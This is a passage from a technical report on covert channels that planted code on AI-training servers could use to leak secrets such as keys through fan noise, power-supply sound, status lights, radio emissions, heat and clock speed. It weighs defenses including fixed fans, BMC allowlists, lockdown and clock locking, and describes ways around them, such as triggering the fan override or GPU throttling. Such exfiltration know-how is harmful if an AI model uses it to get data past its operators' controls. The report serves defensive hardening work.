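Running the fans at full speed all the time is the simplest way to keep them constant. Islam and colleagues mention it as a defense and say it wastes a huge amount of energy. A fan's airflow rises in proportion to its speed, and the pressure it works against rises with the square of the speed. Power is airflow times pressure, so it rises with the cube:

power at new speed ÷ power at old speed = (new speed ÷ old speed)³

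Going from 60 to 100 percent of full speed therefore takes (100 ÷ 60)³, or about 4.6 times the power. The fifth-power formula gives the increase in noise:

| Constant speed | Fan power compared with 60% | Increase in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.6 times | 3 decibels |
| 80% | 2.4 times | 6 decibels |
| 90% | 3.4 times | 9 decibels |
| 100% | 4.6 times | 11 decibels |

Suppose a server's fans use 500 watts at full speed. They would use 108 watts at 60 percent, so running them at full speed adds 392 watts, or about 3,400 kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $340 per server. Running them at a constant 80 percent would add 148 watts and cost about $130 a year.

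The fixed fan speed only has to be high enough to cool the server under the heaviest load the operator allows, so capping the processors' power lowers the speed needed. Fixing the speed would waste a lot of electricity on a server that sits idle most of the day, but less on one that trains AI models around the clock, because its fans already run fast.

Faster fans generally wear out their bearings sooner, although keeping their speed steady may offset some of this. An 11-decibel increase is also a serious problem for people working in the room, where noise may already be high enough to require hearing protection.

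### The emergency override

A server cannot safely keep its fans at a constant speed under all conditions. If a fan fails, a filter clogs or the room overheats, the BMC has to speed up the working fans before the hardware shuts down or is damaged. Planted code could use this exception to send a signal if it can heat the chip past the temperature limit, because the fans would then speed up.

If the fans return to their normal speed as soon as the chip cools, the override works like a crude fan curve, and the code can trigger it repeatedly. A safer design sends the fans to full speed, keeps them there until an operator resets them, and raises an alarm. The code then gets only one signal per reset, but it can still choose when to send it. If the operator resets the fans once a day and a listener can time the change to the nearest minute, the choice among 1,440 possible minutes can carry log₂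 1,440, or about 10.5, bits. Sending a 256-bit key would take more than three weeks and set off an alarm almost every day.

Ideally, code cannot trigger the override. The operator can prevent this by choosing a constant fan speed that keeps the chip below the temperature limit even at its full TDP, with some margin for a warm room. An override would then suggest a hardware or cooling fault, so staff would have a reason to investigate each one.

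### Does the noise of a data hall hide the fans?

Nobody appears to have tested *Fansmitter*, *GPU-FAN* or *SpiralSpy* in a working data hall. The closest evidence comes from a side-channel study by Islam and colleagues, who investigated whether a tenant in a shared data center could hear when its neighbors were using a lot of power and overload the shared supply at those times.

The researchers put 20 Dell servers in a university data center with 14 racks, most of them idle, and placed a microphone in front of the servers. When the power draw of all 20 rose from 2.8 to 4 kilowatts, the recorded noise energy hardly changed, because the air conditioner drowned out the fans. Most of the air conditioner's noise was at low frequencies, so they removed everything below 200 hertz. The remaining noise energy was about 1.7 times as high at 4 kilowatts as at 2.8, and it followed the servers' power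 draw closely. The method also worked when they mixed their servers' sound into a recording from another data center, with the servers supplying only a tenth of the noise energy.

Air-conditioner noise is weak protection against someone who can filter a recording. Noise from other servers may protect better, because it covers the same frequencies. All 20 servers in this experiment changed together, so if each contributed equally to the 70 percent increase, one server alone would have raised the total by only about 3.5 percent. However, a microphone next to that server would pick up a larger change, and code on many servers could act in unison. Islam and colleagues put the practical range at a few meters, although they also mention distances of more than 10 meters.

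They considered playing artificial server noise through loudspeakers to mask the real noise, but doubted that it would hide everything, because the operator does not know where the attacker's microphone is. The added noise would not interfere with a radar. However, a radar aimed at a rack would have to separate the movements of dozens of fans, and Li and colleagues tested no more than three at a time.

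### Fans in liquid-cooled racks, and sound from power supplies

Liquid cooling reduces the problem but often leaves some fans. Coolant removes heat from the processors and GPUs, but fans may still cool the memory, network cards and power supplies. Holding these fans at a constant speed should take little extra power, since they move much less air than the fans in an air-cooled server. The power supply may control its own fan, so BMC settings may not affect it.

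Power supplies also make sound without any fan. Their coils and capacitors vibrate slightly as the current through them changes with the processor's load. In *POWER-SUPPLaY*, Guri (2020) used this sound to send data from a program with no special privileges. One desktop sent 10 bits per second to a phone 2.2 meters away without errors, fast enough to send a 256-bit key in 26 seconds. A small office computer sent 50 bits per second over 60 centimeters without errors, and over 1 meter with a bit error rate of 10 percent. The farthest test reached 6 meters at 5 bits per second, with a bit error rate of 1.2 percent. The paper's abstract pairs the 50-bit rate with a distance of 5 meters, but its error measurements include no rate that high beyond about 1 meter.

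Fixing fan speed has no effect on this channel, and fan noise may not mask it. The main tones in the *Fansmitter* tests were below about 530 hertz, while the one server that Guri recorded was most audible between 8,000 and 17,000 hertz. According to the web page *Acoustic cryptanalysis*, loud fans would probably not prevent eavesdropping on computers through sound.

Guri suggests keeping phones away, jamming the sound, watching for programs that switch their load in unusual ways, and using quieter power supplies or soundproof cases. The server, an IBM machine with two 750-watt power supplies, gave a weak signal even with the phone 20 centimeters away, and Guri left it out of the data tests. How much data a server's power supply could send across a noisy hall is therefore unknown.

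## How can software be kept away from fans, lights and power limits?

Fixed fan speeds, clock limits, power caps and status light settings protect a server only as long as planted code cannot change them. Software can change these settings through the operating system, the BMC and the GPU maker's tools, so an operator has to block all three.

### The routes to the settings

| Route | In-band or out-of-band | What the sender needs | What it can usually change |
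|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system drivers | In-band | Administrator rights on the server | Processor clocks and power caps, network-card lights |
| IPMI over the server's local link | In-band | Usually administrator rights on the server, but no BMC password | Fans, power caps and identification lights, depending on the vendor |
| Redfish | Out-of-band, and in-band on some servers | A BMC account with the right role | Power limits, BMC configuration and, on some models, fans |
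| NVIDIA's management tool | In-band | Administrator rights on the server | GPU clocks, power limits and power smoothing |

On Linux, NVIDIA requires root (administrator) access to lock a GPU's clocks, cap its power or set its target temperature with nvidia-smi, its command-line tool. An older option lets an administrator give ordinary users control of automatic clock boosting. NVIDIA plans to remove it, but operators of older GPUs should check that nobody has switched it on.

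The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) is a long-established standard for sending commands to a BMC. The BMC requires a username and password for commands that arrive over the network, but not for commands from the server itself, which travel over a link on the circuit board. Linux normally lets only root use this link, but code that has taken over the operating system has root access.

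Redfish is a newer standard that works like a web service. A management program sends a request over the management network, and the BMC checks whether the account's role permits it. For the DGX B300, an AI server, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists user roles, fan and power readings, and power capping among the supported features. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes a service called DPS that uses Redfish to set power limits for whole servers, GPUs, CPUs and memory.

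Some servers also offer Redfish to their own operating system through an internal connection to the BMC. The operating system can use IPMI to request a temporary Redfish account, so software with root on the server can log in to the BMC. Lenovo's *PATCH* page explains how to disable the connection or make the BMC refuse such requests. A separate setting can make the BMC accept them again at the next restart, so an operator has to turn that off too.

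### Who can change GPU power profiles

Power smoothing limits how far and how fast a GPU's power draw rises and falls. It might weaken a signal on the power cable, so it matters who can switch it off. According to NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, only an administrator can turn the feature on or off, activate a preset profile or edit a profile's values, which include the power floor and the maximum rate, in watts per second, at which the draw may rise. The rule applies to Blackwell and newer GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, operators of the GB300, a rack-scale system, can set the same values in-band with nvidia-smi or out-of-band with Redfish.

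Planted code with ordinary user rights cannot switch smoothing off, but code with root can. NVIDIA's documentation mentions an administrator override but doesn't explain whether settings made over the management network take precedence over those made on the server. If not, an operator could still have a separate machine check the settings regularly and raise an alarm if they change.

Workload power profiles are a different feature and easier to access. Each profile combines settings such as a power limit and clock speeds to suit a type of job. NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals* lists in-band tools and Redfish as ways to set them. NVIDIA expects most users to pick a profile when they submit a job to a scheduler, the program that assigns work to a cluster's servers, so a user with no administrator rights can change a GPU's power settings once per job.

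Choosing power profiles is a slow way to leak data. If planted code could submit one job a minute and choose among four profiles, it would send 2 bits a minute, and a 256-bit key would take about two hours. The code could signal much faster through the calculations inside each job. An operator who still wants to prevent leaks through profile choice can assign profiles centrally.

### Blocking commands from the host

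The host is the server's main system, as opposed to its BMC. OpenBMC, an open-source project that writes firmware for BMCs, has modes that limit the commands a host can send over the local link. OpenBMC defines two that suit servers in normal use:

- In allowlist mode, the BMC accepts every command until the server finishes its startup checks. After that, it accepts only commands on an approved list.
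- In host-disabled mode, the BMC also accepts every command during the startup checks. It then blocks the link, except for certain requests from the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

Both modes leave the link open at startup because the BIOS needs it. Malware in the operating system cannot use the link then because it is not running yet. Malware in the BIOS could, and it might also benefit from the later exception for BIOS requests.

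An allowlist can let monitoring software on the host keep working while the BMC refuses commands that change a fan speed or a power cap. OpenBMC's developers added commands for reading power draw, temperatures and other sensors to the project's built-in allowlist, *host-ipmid-whitelist.conf*.

The list can vary between server makers even when the mode has the same name. *Make ipmi whitelist optional* (Mauery, 2020) changed OpenBMC so that server makers could substitute their own filter or use none. An operator should ask the vendor for the list, then try to change a fan speed from the host to confirm that the BMC blocks it.

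The host may also be able to change the mode. Intel's add-on for OpenBMC used to reject a host command that switches the BMC from allowlist mode to host-disabled mode. Mutyala treated the rejection as a fault, allowed the command in *ipmi-whitelist:Allow set securitymode cmd from KCS*, and confirmed that it worked from Linux. Switching to a stricter mode does not help an attacker leak data, but an operator should check that the BMC refuses host commands to switch to a looser one.

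### Vendor lockdown modes

Dell's BMC, iDRAC, has a lockdown mode meant to prevent accidental changes to servers in use. Dell's *iDRAC9 System Lockdown* explains that the mode blocks configuration changes through the BMC's web page, Redfish and Dell's command-line tool, RACADM. It still allows power capping, power cycling and health monitoring, and it doesn't affect the operating system's functions. The instructions in Dell's *iDRAC9* also list power caps and restarts as tasks that work during lockdown.

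Under lockdown, therefore, the BMC's power cap and the operating system's own clock and power settings can still change a server's power draw. Lockdown may protect fans better, but an operator who relies on it should test whether fan speeds stay fixed when someone tries to change them from the host and from the management network. Anyone with a suitable BMC account can also turn lockdown off with one command, so that account needs as much protection as the settings.

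### Disk, router and network-card lights

Status lights can send data much faster than fans, but the receiver needs a clear view of them. In *LED-it-GO*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) sent data through the disk-activity light on desktop computers. A light sensor could receive up to 4,000 bits per second, while cameras received 15 to 120. At night, the researchers detected the signals from outside the building, 20 meters away. People cannot see the flicker at high speeds, and they expect a disk light to blink anyway.

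In *xLED*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) tested three home routers. One router sent 3,555 bits per second through a single light to a light sensor, with a bit error rate under 5 percent. Most cameras could receive about 15 bits per second per light, and a fast action camera up to 120. A camera can tell lights apart, so the researchers put the limit for eight lights at 960 bits per second. The code has to run on the router or switch, so an attacker who controls only a server would also have to take over the network equipment. The researchers did not test data-center switches.

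*ETHERLED* (Guri, 2022) reported that a network card's lights could send 1 to 2 bits per second using ordinary settings and 100 bits per second using the card's driver or firmware. The maximum receiving distance was 10 meters for a webcam, 30 for a security camera or smartphone, 50 for an action camera and over 100 with a telescope.

| Light | What the code needs | Highest reported rate | Time for a 256-bit key | How to stop it |
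|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk activity | Ordinary user rights | 4,000 bits per second | Under 0.1 seconds | Disconnect or cover the light |
| Router or switch | Control of the device | 3,555 bits per second, one light | Under 0.1 seconds | Cover the light |
| Network card, through settings | Administrator rights for changing link speed | 2 bits per second | 2 minutes | Fix the light's behavior in the card's memory, or cover it |
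| Network card, through driver or firmware | Control of the driver or firmware | 100 bits per second | 3 seconds | The same, with the memory protected against changes |

The times leave out synchronization and error correction.

The network card's light is the easiest of these to control in firmware. Guri suggests reprogramming the card's settings memory so that the light's color and blinking don't change. This would also stop ordinary programs from controlling the light by generating network traffic. But malware with enough control could rewrite the same memory, so the setting needs write protection to be reliable.

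*LED-it-GO* reports no reliable general command for controlling the disk light, because the motherboard switches it on whenever the disk is busy. Any program that can read a file can therefore make the light blink, and there is no permission an operator could revoke to prevent it. The paper proposes unplugging the light, covering it with black tape or running random disk reads in the background to confuse the receiver. It does not test the random reads, which would also compete with real work for the disk.

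Random blinking on routers would need the manufacturer's help. Some older NVIDIA GPU enclosures have a status light that root can switch between green and amber. Many servers also have an identification light that the BMC can blink to help a technician find the machine, so an operator should check whether the allowlist lets the host control it.

An attacker who took over a data hall's security cameras could use them as receivers. At 15 bits per second, a camera facing a disk light could record a 256-bit key in 17 seconds. Pointing cameras at doors and aisles, away from server panels, would reduce this risk without changing any firmware.

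### Hiding power readings does not hide the power draw

Software can extract secrets from power readings even if it cannot change power settings. In 2020, *PLATYPUS*, by Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, demonstrated this on Linux, which then let any user read Intel's RAPL energy counters. A program without special rights used these readings to work out encryption keys used by the core of the operating system and by an SGX enclave, a protected area meant to keep secrets even from an administrator. This took 26 hours on a quiet machine and 277 hours under realistic conditions. The researchers also used the counters to receive data from another program on the same computer at 18.7 bits per second.

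Linux developers responded by letting only root read the counters. This did not protect enclaves against an attacker who already had root access, so Intel also updated its processors' microcode, a layer of firmware inside the chip, to add random noise to the reported values. In Intel's example, a program uses 169 or 171 joules depending on the secret data, and the filtered reading can be anywhere from 165 to 185. Intel extended the filter to another counter in 2024. AMD processors had a similar weakness and received a similar Linux fix, according to a lecture by Oberhuber (2025) at Graz University of Technology.

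These changes stop ordinary programs from using the counters to spy on each other or to receive a covert message. They don't protect against a sensor on the power cable, because the processor draws the same power as before and its internal power management still uses the unfiltered values.

Filtering the readings could weaken Maya, the power-mask system, which relies on the same counters. Intel reports that filtered and unfiltered readings typically differ by 5 to 15 percent over 100 milliseconds, so the added noise could be as large as the 10 percent error that Maya is designed to allow. Nobody appears to have tested the two together. A version of Maya built into the processor's firmware might avoid the problem by using the unfiltered values.

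Intel's filter does have one feature worth copying. Software can switch it on at any time, and it then stays on until the processor resets. Many Intel processors offer a similar lock for their power limits. If the BIOS set such locks on clocks, fans and power smoothing at every startup, code that later took over the operating system could not undo them. Restarting the server would not help the attacker, because the BIOS would set the locks again before the operating system loaded.

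### Ordinary computation needs no permission

Even if an operator blocks every command, planted code can still vary the power draw through its workload. Shao and colleagues' power-line sender, Guri's power-supply sounds and the disk light all work this way, so access control would not have slowed any of them.

Blocking direct control helps more with fans, because heating the processor changes their speed far more slowly than direct commands do. It also helps with network-card lights, since the 100-bit rate depends on control of the driver or firmware.

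For power draw, access control matters mainly because it protects other defenses. A power floor or a fixed clock may make a workload's signal harder to read, but code that can change these settings can remove the protection just before it transmits.

### What the restrictions cost

If access to the energy counters is restricted, monitoring programs have to run as root, so a flaw in one of them could do more damage. Lipp and colleagues considered removing access altogether, but noted that this would break software that uses the counters to manage heat.

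Closing the host's link to the BMC disables tools on the server that read hardware sensors and fault logs. Staff can still collect this data over the management network, but they need BMC accounts and a working connection. If the operator restricts that network too, some faults that staff could have diagnosed remotely will require a visit to the machine. Covering the lights slows the visit, because technicians often use them to find a failed disk or a disconnected cable.

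An allowlist that omits a required command can stop a server from booting. *Add HIOMAP IPMI cmd to whitelist* (Geissler, 2019) added a command that certain servers needed to boot. With that change and another fix, one model booted in restricted mode. Operators should therefore test a new list on a few machines before using it across a cluster.

Lockdown can also delay security updates. Dell notes that lockdown blocks server and cluster firmware updates through one of its management tools, so staff using that tool have to unlock the machines, install the update and lock them again. The settings are exposed while the machines are unlocked, and an operator who avoids unlocking them may leave known flaws in place.

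Power limits are the hardest setting to freeze, because operators change them to save electricity or to reduce demand when a utility asks. A practical compromise is to allow changes only from the management network, through a few closely guarded accounts, and to give monitoring software read-only access. Operators can then still adjust power across the cluster, but a program running on a server cannot change that server's limit.

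## Do fixed or randomized clock speeds stop power, heat and radio leaks?

Locking a processor's clock at one speed stops leaks that travel through the speed itself, which another program can detect by timing its own work. It only weakens leaks through power, heat and radio emissions, because a program can still vary all three by switching between heavy computation and idling. Changing the clock speed at random usually protects less, because an observer can often detect the changes and correct for them.

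### How the clock affects power

Most of the variation in a chip's power draw comes from transistors switching on and off. Zhang, Vega and Taylor (2016), in *Power Side Channels in Security ICs*, a review of defenses for cryptographic chips, give this power as proportional to:

activity × frequency × capacitance × voltage²

Activity measures how much of the circuit switches in each clock cycle. Capacitance is a fixed property of the circuit. DVFS changes frequency and voltage together, because a slower circuit can run on a lower voltage. Locking the clock holds the frequency steady and usually keeps the voltage mostly steady, but activity still depends on what the program is doing.

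Suppose a chip runs at 2 gigahertz and 1 volt when busy, and DVFS drops it to 1 gigahertz and 0.8 volts when the program goes quiet. The quiet program also causes only a quarter as much switching per cycle. If the busy chip draws 100 units of power, the formula gives:

| Clock setting | Busy | Quiet | Swing | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 100 | 8 | 92 | 100% |
| Locked at 2 gigahertz | 100 | 25 | 75 | 66% |
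| Locked at 1 gigahertz | 32 | 8 | 24 | 7% |

Locking the clock at its top speed leaves two thirds of the signal. Locking it at the low speed removes most of the signal but halves the chip's speed. The example ignores the power a chip draws when nothing switches. Including it would raise every figure but change the swings only slightly.

Heat and radio emissions vary with a chip's power draw. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and changes in current create magnetic fields and radio waves around the voltage regulators and power supply.

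### Locking the clock against a radio channel

*COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) tested clock locking against a covert channel that uses radio emissions from a computer's power supply. The sending program needs no special privileges and also works inside a virtual machine. A phone or laptop with a one-dollar antenna can receive the signal from 2 meters away. Three desktop computers sent 200 bits per second without errors, and 1,000 bits per second with bit error rates of 0.8 to 1.8 percent. At the higher rate, sending a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a second.

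Guri locked the processor at five speeds and measured the signal-to-noise ratio at each. An increase of 10 decibels means the ratio is ten times higher. The last column of the table below applies the Shannon–Hartley formula to those measurements.

| Locked speed | Signal-to-noise ratio | As a plain ratio | Maximum rate per hertz (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 gigahertz | 35 decibels | 3,200 | 11.6 |
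| 4 gigahertz | 30 decibels | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 3 gigahertz | 28 decibels | 630 | 9.3 |
| 2 gigahertz | 22 decibels | 160 | 7.3 |
| 1 gigahertz | 15 decibels | 32 | 5.0 |

Lowering the processor's clock speed from 4.8 to 1 gigahertz made the signal 100 times weaker, but the channel could still carry 43 percent as much data. The processor lost almost four fifths of its speed. Guri concluded that locking the clock has a limited effect and does not prevent the signal. He did not report how many bits got through with the clock locked, so the effect on a real transmission is uncertain.

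The lower clock speed probably weakened the signal more than locking the clock did. A 100-fold drop in signal strength means a tenfold drop in the size of the swings. The power formula predicts about a tenfold drop if the voltage also fell by around 30 percent, though Guri gives no voltages.

An attacker could make up for the loss by moving the receiver closer. On one of the desktops, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 50 decibels right beside the computer to 30 at 80 centimeters, the same 20-decibel loss as from locking the clock at 1 gigahertz. A better antenna would also help. With special antennas, Guri still measured 7 decibels at 6 meters.

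Running random calculations on the same processor disturbed the signal more than locking did. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 37 decibels to 7.5 with 16 jamming threads (small tasks that run in parallel) and to 1.5 with 48. The jamming takes processor time from real work, and Guri warns that malicious code could evade or tamper with it.

Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their power-line channel. They lowered the processor's maximum speed in steps from 3.68 to 0.79 gigahertz, without locking the speed, and sent 100 blocks of data at each setting. The bit error rate rose as the computer slowed down and used less power. Restricting the sender to a single processor core also increased errors, but the sender could still transmit 25.94 bits per second, compared with 28.48 at best.

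### Why idle states matter too

A processor with a locked clock can still turn parts off when idle. Intel calls a processor's frequency and voltage levels P-states and its idle levels C-states. In deeper C-states, the processor stops the clock to unused parts or lowers their voltage.

In 2020, Sehatbakhsh, Yilmaz and colleagues measured how these states affect radio emissions from a laptop's voltage regulator (*A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers by Exploiting Electromagnetic Emanations*). The regulator delivers current in bursts, typically every 1 to 4 microseconds, which creates a radio signal at 250 kilohertz to 1 megahertz. When the processor is idle, the regulator skips some bursts to save energy, so the signal weakens. A pocket-sized receiver costing less than $30 can pick up the difference. With a larger antenna, it worked from several meters away or through an office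 wall.

The researchers ran a program that alternated between work and rest, then changed the power settings in the BIOS:

| Setting | Radio signal |
|---|---|
| P-states and C-states both on | Rises and falls with the program |
| Only P-states off | Still rises and falls, with no loss of data rate |
| Only C-states off | Still rises and falls, with no loss of data rate |
| Both off | Stronger, but constant |

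With both off, the processor stayed at its normal voltage and frequency. Even when it had no work, it kept executing instructions because the operating system ran an empty loop. The regulator therefore never needed to skip bursts. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the channel works only if the processor can switch between at least one high-power state and one low-power state.

This may help explain why locking alone did not stop COVID-bit. Guri describes locking the frequency but does not mention turning off idle states, so the processor may still have powered down between bursts of work. The two experiments also measured different parts of the computer at different radio frequencies, so turning off both kinds of states might work less well against COVID-bit.

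A constant radio signal from the regulator also does not prove that the power draw is constant. An empty loop uses less power than heavy calculation at the same clock speed, and a sensor on the power cable could detect the difference. The test program switched only between simple additions and rest. A sender that alternated between light and very heavy calculations would be a harder test.

Turning off idle states wastes electricity whenever the machine has little to do. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues call this waste significant for laptops. It should matter less on a server that trains models around the clock, because its processors are rarely idle for long.

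DVFS in GPUs produces radio emissions that a receiver can pick up from more than 6 meters away and through thick walls. Locking the GPU's clock should weaken the part of that signal caused by frequency changes.

### Hertzbleed: when the frequency is the leak

Locking the clock speed works much better against attacks that extract information from the frequency itself. In 2022, researchers described one such attack on a web page, *Hertzbleed Attack*. They found that a modern processor near its power limit can change its clock speed depending on the numbers it is processing. For example, it can run at a different speed when adding 2022 and 23823 than when adding 2022 and 24436.

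A change in clock speed changes how long a calculation takes, so an attacker can learn about power draw by timing the calculation instead of using a power meter. The researchers sent requests to a server, timed the replies and recovered complete keys for SIKE, an encryption scheme that other researchers later broke mathematically. Recovering a key took 36 hours with one software library and 89 with another. Programmers had designed both libraries to take the same number of steps whatever the key, but the total time still varies if the steps run faster or slower.

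In 2023, the Hertzbleed researchers extended the attack to two more cryptographic schemes and used it to read pixels from other websites in Chrome. The 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes a similar attack on Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

The most direct fix is to turn off frequency boost (Intel's Turbo Boost), which raises the clock above its base speed when there is power and cooling to spare. When the researchers turned it off, the clock stayed at its base frequency and the leak disappeared. They warn that some systems may still change frequency with the data. A low power cap could cause this by forcing the processor to slow down.

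The Hertzbleed researchers nevertheless advise against turning boost off, because it would "significantly impact performance". The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein disputes this on his blog, cr.yp.to (2023). He points out that they give no figures, and that an earlier version of their page called the impact "extreme". He cites measurements by the programmer Aleksey Shipilëv, who built and tested a large software package on a 32-core AMD processor:

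| Setting | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Boost on | 24.5 minutes | 540 kilojoules |
| Boost off | 26 minutes | 410 kilojoules |
| Power limited to 125 watts | 28.5 minutes | 340 kilojoules |

In a single test of a job that kept many cores busy, turning boost off made the job 6 percent slower and cut its energy use by 24 percent. A program that uses only one core could slow down much more, since some laptop processors boost to over twice their base speed. The power limit saved the most energy, but it makes the clock depend on power draw again. Bernstein expects that fixing the clock at a medium speed would save about as much, and it would avoid this problem.

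The alternative is to rewrite the software that handles secrets. A fix for SIKE slowed one step of the scheme by 5 percent in one library and 11 percent in another, but it blocked only one attack. A more general method splits each secret bit into random parts. Bernstein cites a version of Kyber that ran about four times slower with this method and still leaked to later attacks. Turning off boost protects every program on the machine, including those nobody has rewritten.

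Planted code could make a Hertzbleed attack easier. Bernstein notes that the victim program does not have to use the whole processor. Another program can supply most of the load and hold the power draw just below the point where the clock changes, so that small differences in the victim's work trigger a change. On an air-gapped server, the planted code could also time the victim locally, without sending anything over a network.

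Two programs can also deliberately use clock speed to exchange data. *TurboCC* (2020) describes a covert channel that works because Turbo Boost lowers its maximum speed as more cores become active. It carried up to 61 bits per second on an idle computer, enough to send a 256-bit key in just over four seconds, and up to 43 bits per second on one that was 25 percent busy. The channel works only within one machine, but a program with access to a secret could use it to pass the secret to a program that can send it out. Locking the clock at or below its base speed should close this channel, because the receiving program would have no change in speed to detect.

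### Random clocks in cryptographic chips

Chip designers have tried changing the clock at random to protect encryption keys from attackers who record the chip's power use. The attacker guesses part of a key, predicts how much power the chip would use if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with thousands of recordings. The correct guess matches best. Random changes in frequency and voltage disrupt the comparison because the recordings no longer line up.

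In 2007, Baddam and Zwolinski, in *Evaluation of Dynamic Voltage and Frequency Scaling*, tested this defense in a simulation of part of a chip that performs AES, a standard encryption method. They tried to find 8 bits of the key, which have 256 possible values:

1. Without a defense, 10,000 encryptions revealed the correct value.
2. With random frequency and voltage, the same attack picked a wrong value.
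3. They then looked at the power recording and saw a spike at the start of each clock cycle, when many transistors switch at once. The distance between spikes gave the frequency.
4. Each frequency had its own voltage, so they could look that up too.
5. They adjusted their power predictions for both, ran the attack again and found the correct value.

The researchers read the frequencies by hand and did not find a way to automate this. An attacker would also face more noise in real recordings than in the simulation. The weakness is still basic, because the clock leaves a trace in the signal it is supposed to disguise.

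Baddam and Zwolinski then kept the frequency fixed and changed only the voltage, which made the match for the correct key at least five times weaker. The number of recordings an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of that factor, so the attack would take about 25 times as many. Zhang and colleagues point out that the key was still detectable in those tests.

Other designs choose frequency and voltage separately, so that knowing one does not reveal the other. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulation in which only 2 of 500 attacks ranked the correct key value first, about the same success rate as guessing among 256 values. The design has to run the chip outside its normal safety margins, so it needs extra circuits to correct errors. Chen, Goins and colleagues (2023) studied chips with several areas whose voltages change independently, and developed a machine-learning attack that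 works when there are three or fewer such areas.

Random clocks may be more useful as one layer of a defense. Zhang and colleagues cite a reprogrammable chip that combined these clocks with added noise and randomly split secrets, and withstood a common class of attacks through 100 million recordings. An operator cannot add most of these features to a finished server.

### Random clocks against a deliberate sender

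A covert sender has an easier task than someone attacking an encryption chip, because it can choose to make large changes in power draw. Suppose a GPU draws 100 watts when idle and 400 to 700 watts when busy, depending on a random clock. The receiver can read anything above 250 watts as a one and anything below as a zero, and it will get every bit right without knowing the clock speed.

To hide this signal, the random settings would also have to make a busy GPU look idle at times, or an idle one look busy. That requires forced pauses and dummy work as well as clock changes. In the Maya tests, randomizing all three still left 94 percent of programs identifiable. Random clocks would also slow synchronous training whenever one GPU ran more slowly than the others.

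A randomized clock can still disturb a sender that depends on precise timing. If the sender's code counts instructions to decide when each bit ends, its bits will vary in length. The code can avoid this by using the computer's timer, which normally runs at a constant rate whatever the processor's speed.

### Spread-spectrum clocking

Many computers already vary their clock speeds slightly to meet radio interference rules, which limit how strong a device's emissions can be at any one frequency. A steady clock concentrates its energy in narrow peaks, which may exceed the limit. Spread-spectrum clocking moves the frequency back and forth over a small range, which spreads the same energy over a wider band and lowers the peaks.

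A typical 100-megahertz clock slows by up to 0.5 percent and speeds up again about 30,000 times a second, which spreads its energy over 500 kilohertz. At these frequencies, a standard interference test measures a band 120 kilohertz wide, so it captures roughly a quarter of the energy at a time. The reading falls by about 6 decibels, although the clock emits as much energy as before.

Because the pattern repeats and is not secret, an eavesdropper's receiver can do what a test instrument does not: record the whole 500 kilohertz, work out where the clock is in its cycle, and shift each part of the recording back in frequency by the right amount. This gathers the energy into a narrow peak again and recovers most of the 6 decibels. Any message in the strength of the signal is still there.

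A secret, irregular pattern of clock-frequency changes would be harder to follow, but a receiver could still read the frequency at each moment from the emission. Spread-spectrum clocking also does little about slower signals. COVID-bit uses radio frequencies below 60 kilohertz, which come from the timing of the workload and its effect on the power supply. Operators should leave spread-spectrum clocking on where the rules require it but not count it as protection against covert channels.

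### Heat channels

Heat is the slowest of these channels because computers and the air around them take time to warm up and cool down. BitWhisper, a 2015 attack, used heat to pass data between two air-gapped computers. Shao and colleagues list its speed as 0.0022 bits per second over 40 centimeters, or about 8 bits an hour. If one of the computers were connected to the internet, it could forward the data.

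At that rate, a 256-bit key takes more than 32 hours to leak. An operator who replaces keys every eight hours would expose at most 63 bits of each, well within the limit that follows from Gligor's reasoning. Moving computers with different levels of security farther apart would also help, without slowing processing.

Fixing the fans could make a heat channel somewhat easier to read in a server. If the airflow is constant, the air leaving the server warms up in proportion to its power draw:

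temperature rise in °C ≈ watts ÷ (1,200 × airflow in cubic meters per second)

At an airflow of 0.05 cubic meters per second, each extra 100 watts warms the outgoing air by about 1.7 °C. Fans that speed up with the load would hide part of this rise. If a sensor behind the server could read one bit a minute, reading a 256-bit key would take a little over four hours, but no published test seems to have measured this rate. Keeping visitors and unapproved sensors away from the back of the rack is a more practical defense than slowing the processors.

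### Which GPU clocks can be locked

NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool can lock the main processing clock on data-center GPUs from the Volta generation (2017) onward, and the memory clock from the Ampere generation (2020) onward. AMD's tools can cap the processing clock on its recent data-center GPUs to make performance more even. A cap sets only a maximum speed, so the clock can still slow down.

Zhang and Kandemir found in *Veiled Pathways* that programs can also use changes in a GPU's memory frequency as a covert channel and a side channel. Locking the memory clock should stop this. They found three other leaks that depend on how busy the GPU's video and image units are, so a fixed clock would not remove them.

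No new covert channel based on GPU clock speed seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) describes a different kind of channel, in which two programs on one GPU communicate by competing for the hardware that fetches data from memory. It worked on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and could carry more data on each newer one. Locking the clocks would not stop the programs from competing, so programs that must not communicate are safer on separate GPUs.

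A locked GPU clock can also change, because the firmware lowers it when the GPU reaches its power or temperature limit. Planted code could trigger this with a very heavy load and bring back the frequency changes that the operator wanted to remove. As with a fixed fan speed, the operator can prevent this by choosing a setting that keeps the GPU below both limits under the heaviest load, and testing it under such a load.

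## How do GPU power smoothing and rack energy storage work?

A GPU with a locked clock still draws less power whenever its work pauses. Power smoothing makes the GPU burn extra power during those pauses. Rack energy storage lets the GPU's draw vary but evens out the power the rack takes from the building. Engineers developed both to protect the electrical grid from the power swings of AI training, and the published tests measure their effects on the grid, not on covert channels.

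### Why a whole site's power swings together

In synchronous training, all GPUs finish each step before any starts the next. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describe how this affects power:

1. Each GPU processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. Its draw is close to its TDP.
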